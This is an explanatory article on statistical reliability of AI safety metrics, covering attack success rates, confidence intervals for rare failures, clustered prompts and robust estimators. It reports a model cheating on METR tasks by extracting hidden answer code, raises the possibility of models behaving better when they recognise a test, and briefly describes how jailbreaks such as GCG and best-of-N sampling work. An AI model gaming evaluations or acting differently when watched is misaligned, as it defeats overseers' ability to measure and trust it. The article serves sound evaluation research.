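# Statistical reliability of AI safety metrics under distribution shift and adversarial data

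## What safety metrics estimate and how their data go wrong

An AI safety metric is a number that describes how often, how badly or under what circumstances an AI system behaves in ways people want to prevent. Developers publish these metrics when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare attacks and defences. Most concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which produce text or take actions in response to a written request (a prompt).

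An evaluator cannot observe every response a model will ever give, so they run it on a limited set of prompts or tasks, score the results and report a summary. That summary is an estimate, like an opinion poll in which a few hundred answers stand in for millions. Statisticians have good methods for estimating its likely error, but these methods rely on assumptions about how the data were produced. Safety data often violate those assumptions, and sometimes a person or a model has a motive to cause the violation.

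### Four kinds of metric

The simplest metric is a rate, such as the share of harmful outputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports one for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The researchers had a judge (a model that labels outputs in place of a person) check each task for forbidden actions, such as exposing personal data, and reported the share of tasks without a violation.

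An average severity score accounts for how bad violations are as well as how often they occur. Rabanser and colleagues weighted each violating task by its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. The violation rate times the average weight is the expected severity per task. An agent with eight low-severity violations in 100 tasks scores 0.02, the same as an agent with two high-severity ones, although most people would much rather use the first agent. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging hides rare catastrophes.

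The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces an output scored as harmful. An attack, or jailbreak, typically rewords a request or adds text to it so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse. If the attacker can try each request repeatedly and one success is enough, the ASR reflects the worst of many outputs rather than a typical one.

The last kind is a quantity that an analyst obtains by fitting a statistical model. The best-known example is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how it measures this. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, pays professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI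 agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can take this form:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

The fit gives a and b. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, t = 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%. With b = 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. The success rate on a single task can differ from the curve's value at that length. An agent running GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

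A fitted metric depends on the shape of the curve as well as on the data. In METR's curve, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A reliable estimate also requires tasks near the point where the curve crosses 50% success. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated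 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### One figure, several estimands

An estimand is the quantity an evaluator wants to know, defined for a stated population and set of conditions. An estimator is the rule for calculating a number from the records, such as dividing the number of harmful outputs by the total number of outputs. The estimate is the result.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can look comparable but estimate different quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines a study that reported an ASR of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for another, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on the same model. GCG automatically searches for a string of characters to append to a request. The study's researchers generated one output per request for GCG. For their own jailbreak, they generated 392 outputs per request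 and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore weak evidence about which method is stronger.

Even an ordinary benchmark score can be used to estimate two different quantities. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds error. NIST points out in its announcement of the report, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

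The table applies the same reasoning to a reported figure of "2% harmful".

| How the evaluator reached 2% | Estimand | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 500 benchmark prompts drew a harmful answer, and only these prompts matter | Harmful rate on these 500 prompts | The only random error is variation in the model's answers |
| The same 10 of 500, with the prompts as a sample of a wider class | Harmful rate over all such prompts | The choice of prompts adds error |
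| One attack attempt on each of 500 harmful requests | One-shot ASR | Repeated attempts may succeed far more often |
| 50 attempts on each request, where one success is enough | Best-of-50 ASR | If all requests are equally hard, a single attempt works about 0.04% of the time |
| A random sample of users' conversations | Harmful share of actual use | The figure depends on what users ask for |
| Average severity of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Expected severity per output | 2% of outputs at the top weight, or 8% at a weight of 0.25 |

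A best-of-50 rate can't be calculated from a one-shot rate alone, because it also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If every request has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, 50 attempts succeed on about 64% of requests, but if 2% of requests always succeed and the others never do, 50 attempts still succeed on only 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this with two Llama 2 chat models and 100 malicious prompts. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% under almost all of 49 output settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the output more random.

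### Random error

Even when the estimand is clear, the estimate varies from sample to sample. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. For a rate p from n independent records, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

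A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method with a known success rate. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, and if it has only 80%, readers will trust the range too much. The several formulas for calculating a rate's confidence interval differ most when samples are small.

Comparisons between models usually rely on a significance test. The test's false positive rate is the probability that it indicates a difference when none exists, conventionally set at 5%. (This is different from a judge's false positives, which are harmless outputs that it labels harmful.) Power is the probability that the test detects a difference that does exist. Beyer and colleagues examined a claim by OpenAI researchers that the company's o1 model was better than its competitors both at refusing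 harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they estimated from a published chart that o1 handled 232 correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, was about 0.12, so the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

The two models may still differ. If their true rates were exactly 92.8% and 88.8%, a test with 250 prompts per model would detect the difference only about one time in three. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 815 prompts per model, if the two sets of answers are independent. OpenAI's researchers also had larger internal datasets, which is why Beyer and colleagues accept the overall finding.

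All these calculations assume that records are sampled independently from the same population. Independence means that, once the underlying rate is known, the outcome of one record gives no information about the outcome of another. Ten rewordings of one request are not independent, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Counting them as ten records in n therefore overstates how much the evaluator has learned.

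For records to be "drawn from the same population", each must come from the population specified in the estimand, with the same model version, settings and scoring standard. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A success rate on such prompts does not estimate how often a model complies with forbidden requests, however many prompts the set contains.

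### Four departures from the textbook case

Outliers are records that lie far from the rest. Many are contamination, meaning they come from a process other than the one being measured, which violates the assumption that all records come from a single population. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, it changed or removed tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or an agent could easily score well without doing the work. A few defective tasks can greatly affect an estimate when data are scarce. The earlier suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the new one has 31.

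Even when every record is genuine, skewed or heavy-tailed values can violate the assumption that the sample average roughly follows a normal distribution, with a spread that the analyst can estimate from the sample. If 999 in 1,000 outputs cause one dollar of damage each and the remaining one causes 10,000 dollars, the true average is about 11 dollars. But about 61% of samples of 500 outputs contain no costly case. An evaluator with such a sample will report an average of one dollar and a standard error of zero.

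Distribution shift occurs when people apply a metric to conditions that differ from those in which it was computed. It breaks the assumption that the population tested is the population of interest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based time horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, he puts the real-work horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based figures are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of that gap has other causes. METR times people who are new to a task, whereas a specialist may be up to ten times faster, and Naam extrapolates his benchmark figures from a general capability index. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so distribution shift very likely explains part of the gap.

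Adversarial data violate the assumption that records are produced without regard to the result, because whoever produces them, whether an attacker, a contributor or the tested model itself, acts in a way that changes the metric. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating, a choice that the standard error does not reflect.

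A larger sample reduces some of these errors more than others. The average squared error of an estimate is the sum of its variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and its squared bias, which need not shrink. More data dilute a fixed number of stray records, though not a constant share of them, and will eventually include the rare, severe cases, though this may take a very large sample. The bias from distribution shift and adversarial generation stays the same size as the sample grows. Suppose a model gives harmful output on 2% of test prompts and 3% of prompts in real use. With 400 test prompts, a standard 95% interval contains the 3% about 70% of the time. With 10,000 it almost never does, because the interval narrows around 2%. Likewise, if a model exploits the same bug in every run, a thousand more runs will not remove the resulting error.

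### Where noise enters a safety evaluation

Beyer and colleagues traced these problems through the stages of a typical jailbreak evaluation, starting with the dataset. Common datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and published evaluations have used as few as 40, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. The prompts also tend to be short, repetitive and in English, so collecting more of the same kind would reduce random error but would not make the dataset more representative of real use.

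Small technical choices at the attack stage change the measured ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 prompts against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied details such as the template around the user's message, the model's numerical precision and the filter for impossible inputs. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% among reasonable set-ups, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Against an older Llama model, mishandling one invisible white-space token cut the ASR from 91% to 63%. A confidence interval from any one of these runs would not account for this variation.

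Most evaluators generate answers with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Deployed chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so testing one greedy answer per prompt can miss a harmful answer that users would see once in 50 tries. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that seemed robust under greedy decoding produced harmful content a significant fraction of the time under realistic sampling.

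Automated judges add their own errors. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5,269,564 outputs from ten attacks on 25 models. The stricter judge consistently gave lower ASRs, by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models. Because the gap varied, the choice of judge can change how models rank. In a comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, the automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Sonnet's, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38). Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless outputs about 39% of the time.

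Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Attacks take substantial resources to run, small datasets let researchers test ideas quickly, and fields such as image generation have advanced rapidly with flawed metrics. They accept that a small sample is enough when the effect is large, and cite an attack that reached very high success rates on 50 prompts. This justifies using a small sample to show that an attack works, but 50 prompts are far too few to rank two models that differ by four points, and the choice of judge alone can reverse their order.

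## Intervals for failure rates from small or clustered samples

An evaluator who finds x harmful outputs among n independent prompts estimates the failure rate as p̂ = x/n. Safety evaluators often have only a few hundred prompts and a model that rarely fails, so the choice of confidence interval formula matters a great deal.

### Four formulas

The most common choice is the normal-approximation interval, also known as the Wald interval:

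p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent records roughly follows a normal distribution. This approximation is poor when the failure rate is near 0%. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 100 prompts usually contains zero, one or two failures and occasionally four or five. The count can't fall below zero but can be several failures above its average, so its distribution is skewed and a symmetrical interval fits it badly. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed failure rate, p̂. A sample with fewer failures than expected therefore gives a standard error that is too low and an interval that is too narrow, and a sample with no failures gives an interval of zero width.

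The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate rate θ would imply. It contains every θ that lies within z√(θ(1 − θ)/n) of p̂, which works out as:

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would. Software finds both from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

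lower limit = 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
upper limit = 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

With no failures, the lower limit is 0. For independent records, this method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but its intervals are often wider than necessary.

The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates seemed plausible before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Updating it with x failures in n trials gives the posterior distribution, Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior. Given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval.

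The table shows the four intervals for a sample of 100 prompts, in per cent, and their exact coverage at three true failure rates.

| Interval | 0 failures | 1 failure | Coverage at 0.1% | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 10% | 63% | 88% |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 5.4 | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 3.6 | 0.03 to 5.4 | over 99% | 98% | 98% |
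| Beta-Bernoulli | 0.03 to 3.6 | 0.2 to 5.4 | 90% | 92% | 97% |

If the true failure rate is 1%, a sample of 100 prompts has no failures 36.6% of the time, one 37.0%, two 18.5%, three 6.1%, and four or more 1.8%. The Wald interval excludes the true rate when the sample has no failures, and in the very rare samples with six or more, so its coverage is about 63%. The Wilson interval's lower limit is 1.03% with three failures and higher with more, so it excludes the true rate in all of those samples and its coverage is 92%. The Clopper-Pearson interval excludes the true rate only when there are four or more failures, so its coverage is 98%.

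When the Wald interval misses here, it is nearly always because the evaluator saw no failures and reported a model as safer than it is. The Wilson interval's misses at this rate all overstate the danger, which is usually a much less harmful error when deciding whether to release a model.

The Beta-Bernoulli interval also has a weakness when the true failure rate is very close to zero. With no failures in 100 prompts, its lower limit is 0.025%, so it almost always excludes the model's true rate if that rate is below 0.025%. An evaluator who only wants to know how high the rate could be can avoid this by reporting a one-sided upper limit.

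### When the test finds no failures

Evaluators of well-behaved models often see no failures at all. If the true rate is θ, the probability of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 0 failures in 300 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0%. The upper limit of the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is higher, at 1.2%, because that interval leaves only 2.5% for each tail.

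A model with a failure rate below 1% can still cause a lot of harm. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of passing a 300-prompt test without a failure, and would then fail about 5,000 times in a million similar requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 prompts if the model never fails and 473 if it fails once.

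These bounds assume that the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest and that the model does not recognise the test and behave better because of it.

### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these intervals in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using artificial data with known success rates. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total. They repeated the experiment five times with different random numbers, and the coverage figures had standard errors of around 0.1 percentage points or less.

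Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. The bootstrap's coverage was also too low. This method repeatedly samples the observed records with replacement (10,000 times in this study) and bases the interval on the spread of the results. It gives no useful interval when the records contain no failures, because the new samples won't contain any either. The Wilson and Bayesian Beta-Bernoulli intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage, and they recommend either one. Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. On real benchmarks with 15 and 20 questions, some Wald intervals extended beyond 0% or 100% and others had zero width.

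The shortfall of 2.5 points understates the problem for safety work because the experiment draws rates uniformly. Only about one in 20 of these rates lies below 5%, and one in 100 lies below 1%. The average of 92.5% therefore mostly reflects moderate rates, where the Wald interval works well, rather than the low rates where its coverage falls to 63% or 10%.

The design also favours the Bayesian interval. If the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior, a 95% credible interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate 95% of the time on average. Its good result in the main experiment is therefore no evidence that it would do well on rates from a different distribution.

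Bowyer and colleagues anticipated this objection and reran the experiment with other true rates while keeping the uniform prior. They drew rates from distributions centred on about 17%, 50% and 83%, and also fixed the rate at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each fixed value. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank quickly as the samples grew, and coverage generally did not drop below that of the Wald interval. These checks answer the objection fairly well, but they don't settle what happens near zero, because the lowest failure rate they focus on is 5%, which corresponds to a 95% success rate. The exact figures in the table fill some of that gap, since they include a true rate of 1%, where the Bayesian interval's coverage is below 95% but still far better than Wald's.

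### The case for the normal approximation

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem for any evaluation whose scores have finite variance and which has "a large number of questions". He considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. The central limit theorem method is simple, works for scores that aren't just 0 or 1, and extends easily to comparisons between models. Miller also suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. In his example, detecting a three-point difference between two models with 80% power takes 969 questions.

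Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples, and Miller's argument assumes a large sample, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither paper specifies how large a sample is large enough, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately decline to name a threshold. For a failure rate, the expected number of failures is a better guide than the number of prompts. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 50%, the Wald interval contains the true rate 94% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, it does so only 80% of the time with 300 prompts and 93% with 1,000. An evaluator who expects fewer than about ten failures has little reason to use the Wald interval, especially since the Wilson interval takes one line of code.

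Miller's framework is more useful for a problem that none of the four basic formulas addresses, which is that prompts often come in groups.

### Clustered prompts

A cluster is a group of records whose outcomes tend to go together, such as ten rewordings of one harmful request, the same question in several languages, or repeated answers to one prompt. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data of this kind:

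SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on prompt i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum is over every pair of prompts in the same cluster, and each term is the product of their two scores' deviations from the average. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. If all scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single record.

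Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats each maths question in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed. The threefold increase on DROP means that its 9,622 questions are as informative as about 1,030 independent ones.

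Many evaluators seem to skip this step or similar ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct values would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The paper handles paraphrased questions by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases, instead of resampling individual records.

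An evaluator planning a test can estimate how much clustering will reduce precision. If every cluster has m prompts and the outcomes of two prompts in the same cluster have correlation r, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent prompts. With ten rewordings per request and r = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 500 prompts give about as much precision as 91 independent ones.

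Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Suppose the 300 prompts without a failure were 30 requests in ten versions each, and the model always fails on either all versions of a request or none. The test then amounts to 0 failures in 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

### Too few clusters

The clustered standard error is reliable only with many clusters, no matter how many prompts each contains. Miller's three benchmarks have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, but a safety test may cover only 10 or 20 distinct requests.

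If a test has 20 requests in ten versions each, and the model fails on all ten versions of one request and on nothing else, the failure rate is 10 in 200, or 5%. The ordinary standard error is 1.5 points, which gives an interval from 2% to 8%. The clustered standard error is 4.9 points, which gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%. This is the same as the Wald interval for one failure in 20, so it accounts for the clusters but is unreliable in the way Wald intervals are for small samples with rates near zero. If the model had passed every prompt, the clustered standard error would have been zero. A Clopper-Pearson interval for one failure in 20 runs from 0.1% to 25%.

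With few clusters, the formula's intervals contain the true failure rate less often than they should, even when that rate is moderate. The formula estimates the spread between clusters from only a few cluster averages, and its multiplier of 1.96 ignores the error in that estimate. If the clusters are of equal size and their averages follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 85% of the time with five clusters and about 90% with ten. Replacing 1.96 with a multiplier from Student's t-distribution (2.78 for five clusters) and slightly enlarging the standard error corrects the coverage in this ideal case, but doesn't correct for the skewness of rare failures.

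Bowyer and colleagues also tested the clustered formula in simulations. They gave each cluster its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and used these rates to generate individual results. In small samples, both the ordinary and the clustered normal intervals fell below their nominal coverage. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters came close to nominal coverage at every sample size.

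That model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of process that it assumes. It still did well when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the overall rate, but the amount of variation between clusters still followed the model's assumption. With only a few clusters, real data provide little evidence about whether that assumption is right. The Bayesian interval is still the better choice for a small clustered test, though its width depends partly on a guess about how different the requests are.

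A simpler option is to count requests instead of prompts and use a Clopper-Pearson interval on the requests. If the evaluator counts a request as failed when any of its ten versions produces a failure, the interval is for a best-of-ten rate rather than the failure rate per prompt.

### A fixed set of questions or a wider population

Repeated answers to the same prompt are clusters as well, and how much they help depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. If an evaluator runs n tasks K times each, the variance of the average over a wider population of tasks is:

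(τ² + w/K) / n

Here τ² is the variance of the true failure probability across tasks, and w is the average variance across runs of a single task. Increasing K, the number of runs per task, shrinks only the w/K term. If the evaluator cares only about these n tasks, τ² drops out and the variance is w/(nK), which approaches zero as K grows.

Suppose a test has 100 prompts from a population in which 10% of prompts cause a failure half the time and the rest never do. The overall failure rate is 5%. With one run per prompt, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the failure rate on those 100 prompts and 2.2 points for the rate in the population. Ten runs per prompt reduce these errors to 0.5 and 1.6 points. With only 100 prompts, no number of runs can bring the population error below 1.5 points. Milletarì and Kundu add that the formula assumes independent draws from the population, and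 that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Greedy decoding removes the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model in that setting. In one of his examples, the success probabilities of true/false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and greedy decoding rounds each one to 0 or 1. This raises the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce, from 1/12 to 1/4.

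In NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026), Keller and colleagues call these two estimands "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The usual standard error is the standard deviation of all the scores divided by √n. According to the report, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation between questions, which doesn't matter when the questions are fixed.

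To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model. A common version of such a model looks like this:

log(p_mi / (1 − p_mi)) = a_m + u_i

Here p_mi is the probability that AI model m fails on question i, a_m describes the AI model, and u_i describes the question. The analyst assumes that all the u_i come from one normal distribution and estimates its spread, rather than treating each u_i as a separate unknown. Results from many AI models on the same questions then help estimate how hard each question is. The population failure rate is the average failure probability over the distribution of u_i.

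Keller and colleagues applied a mixed model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. It also identified the sources of variation. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two kinds of reasoning task, one with simple tables and one with logical arguments. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between attempts at the same question on the argument task. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add new questions to the table task, but would gain relatively more from repeated runs on the argument task.

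The extra precision depends on the assumed shape of the difficulty distribution, as NIST acknowledges in saying that the method works "when well specified". This assumption matters a lot for rare failures. If a model fails on a typical prompt 1.8% of the time (a = −4), the population failure rate is about 2.8% when the standard deviation of u is 1. When it is 2, the rate is about 6.8%, because a small number of prompts are much more likely to cause a failure than the typical one. A test with only a few failures can't distinguish well between these cases. Mixed models are therefore more convincing for accuracy scores, where successes and failures are both common, than for rare harm.

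Mixed models and clustered standard errors are closely related. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one mixed model with random effects for questions and clusters reproduces Miller's formulas for two AI models as special cases and extends them to more than two.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If two models answer the same prompts, the difficulty of the prompts affects both and partly cancels out in the difference. Miller's standard error for the difference takes account of this:

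SE_difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores. In the comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmless prompts, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the required sample from about 815 prompts per model to about 415. To get this saving, the evaluator only has to keep the result for each prompt. Others cannot do the calculation if developers publish only averages.

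Paired comparisons still need a reasonably large sample. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the paired normal interval had too little coverage in small samples, and a Bayesian model of the paired results did better.

### Whether 200 prompts are enough

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,823 harmful questions from six datasets and kept or rewrote 200 of them for their jailbreak benchmark, *GuidedBench*. To justify the size, they cite a bootstrap analysis in which adding more questions would narrow the confidence interval for the attack success rate only slightly.

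The width of an interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each doubling of the sample narrows it by fewer points than the last. At a success rate of 50%, a 95% interval is about 20 percentage points wide with 100 prompts, 14 with 200, 10 with 400 and 7 with 800. Returns diminish across the whole range, so 200 prompts is not a natural cutoff. Whether 14 points is narrow enough depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect.

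The width also depends on the rate. With 200 prompts it is about 6 points at a success rate of 5%, so an average over many weak attacks would understate the uncertainty for a strong one. GuidedBench is somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because it scores each answer by the share of specific harmful details it contains, and partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones. The best attack scored about 30%. At that average, 200 questions give an interval at most 12.7 points wide, and probably narrower. That is enough to show that the attack falls far short of the 90% or more reported for some jailbreaks on earlier benchmarks, but it may not be enough to distinguish an attack that scores 30% from one that scores 25%.

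Results for single topics are much less certain. Huang and colleagues also report scores by topic, but the benchmark has only six questions on terrorism, compared with 27 on harmful ways to make money. If an attack failed on all six, its true success rate on such questions could still be as high as 39%.

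## Finding and handling the few records that decide a result

Changing one record out of n moves a failure rate by at most 1/n, because every record is either 0 or 1. This limit doesn't apply to severity scores, costs and fitted metrics such as the time horizon, so a handful of records can decide the result. Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 outputs for severity from 1 to 100, and 995 of them score 1 while five score 100. The average is 1.495, but it would be 1 without those five records.

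### How far one record can move an estimate

The influence function describes how much an estimate changes when a tiny share of the data moves to a value x. If T(F) is the estimator's value for a distribution F, and δ_x is a distribution with all its weight at x, then:

IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_x) − T(F)] / ε

The influence function of the mean is IF(x) = x − μ, where μ is the mean of F, so a record's influence grows without limit as its value grows. Dividing by n gives the record's approximate effect on a sample average. Each of the five severe records above raises the average by about 0.0985, and each of the others lowers it by about 0.0005. The median's influence function is bounded, and a score of a million has the same effect as any other score above the median.

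The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad records that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad record can do this to the mean, but it takes at least half the sample to do it to the median. The definition assumes that scores have no upper limit. On a scale from 1 to 100, one bad record in 1,000 can shift the mean by at most 0.099.

Huber's contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced, describes how bad records get into the data:

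F = (1 − ε)G + εH

Here G is the process the evaluator wants to measure, H is any other process, such as a faulty logger, and ε is the probability that a given record comes from H. The average of the contaminated data differs from the average of G by ε(μ_H − μ_G), whatever the sample size. The median is much less sensitive. With 10% contamination, it moves at most from the 50th percentile of G to about the 44th or 56th. The model assumes that contamination is random, so it doesn't cover people who choose which records to corrupt.

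### Four estimators and their guarantees

The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest records and averages the rest. Median-of-means divides the records at random into k blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. The table compares these two methods with the mean and the median on the 1,000 severity scores. Its third column assumes scores with no upper limit.

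| Estimator | Influence of one record | Bad records that can break it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Unbounded | 1 | 1.495 |
| Median | Bounded | 500 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, 1% from each end | Bounded | 11 | 1 |
| Median-of-means, 25 blocks of 40 | Bounded | 13, in different blocks | 1 |

Median-of-means has an error guarantee that holds for any distribution with a finite variance σ². Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove it in two steps. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of m records lies within 2σ/√m of the true mean with a probability of at least 3/4. The median of the block averages can miss by more than this only if at least half the blocks do, which has a probability of at most e^(−k/8). With k = 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, this gives:

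|estimate − μ| ≤ σ√(32 ln(1/δ) / n), with probability at least 1 − δ

If an analyst knows only that the variance is finite, the best error bound for the ordinary mean is not much tighter than σ√(1/(nδ)). With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, that is 0.14σ, compared with 0.31σ for median-of-means. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is 1.0σ for the mean and 0.47σ for median-of-means. The two bounds are equal at about 99.4%. The median-of-means guarantee is therefore useful to someone who computes thousands of averages and needs nearly all of them to be close to the true values, but it is no reason to prefer the method for a single 95% interval.

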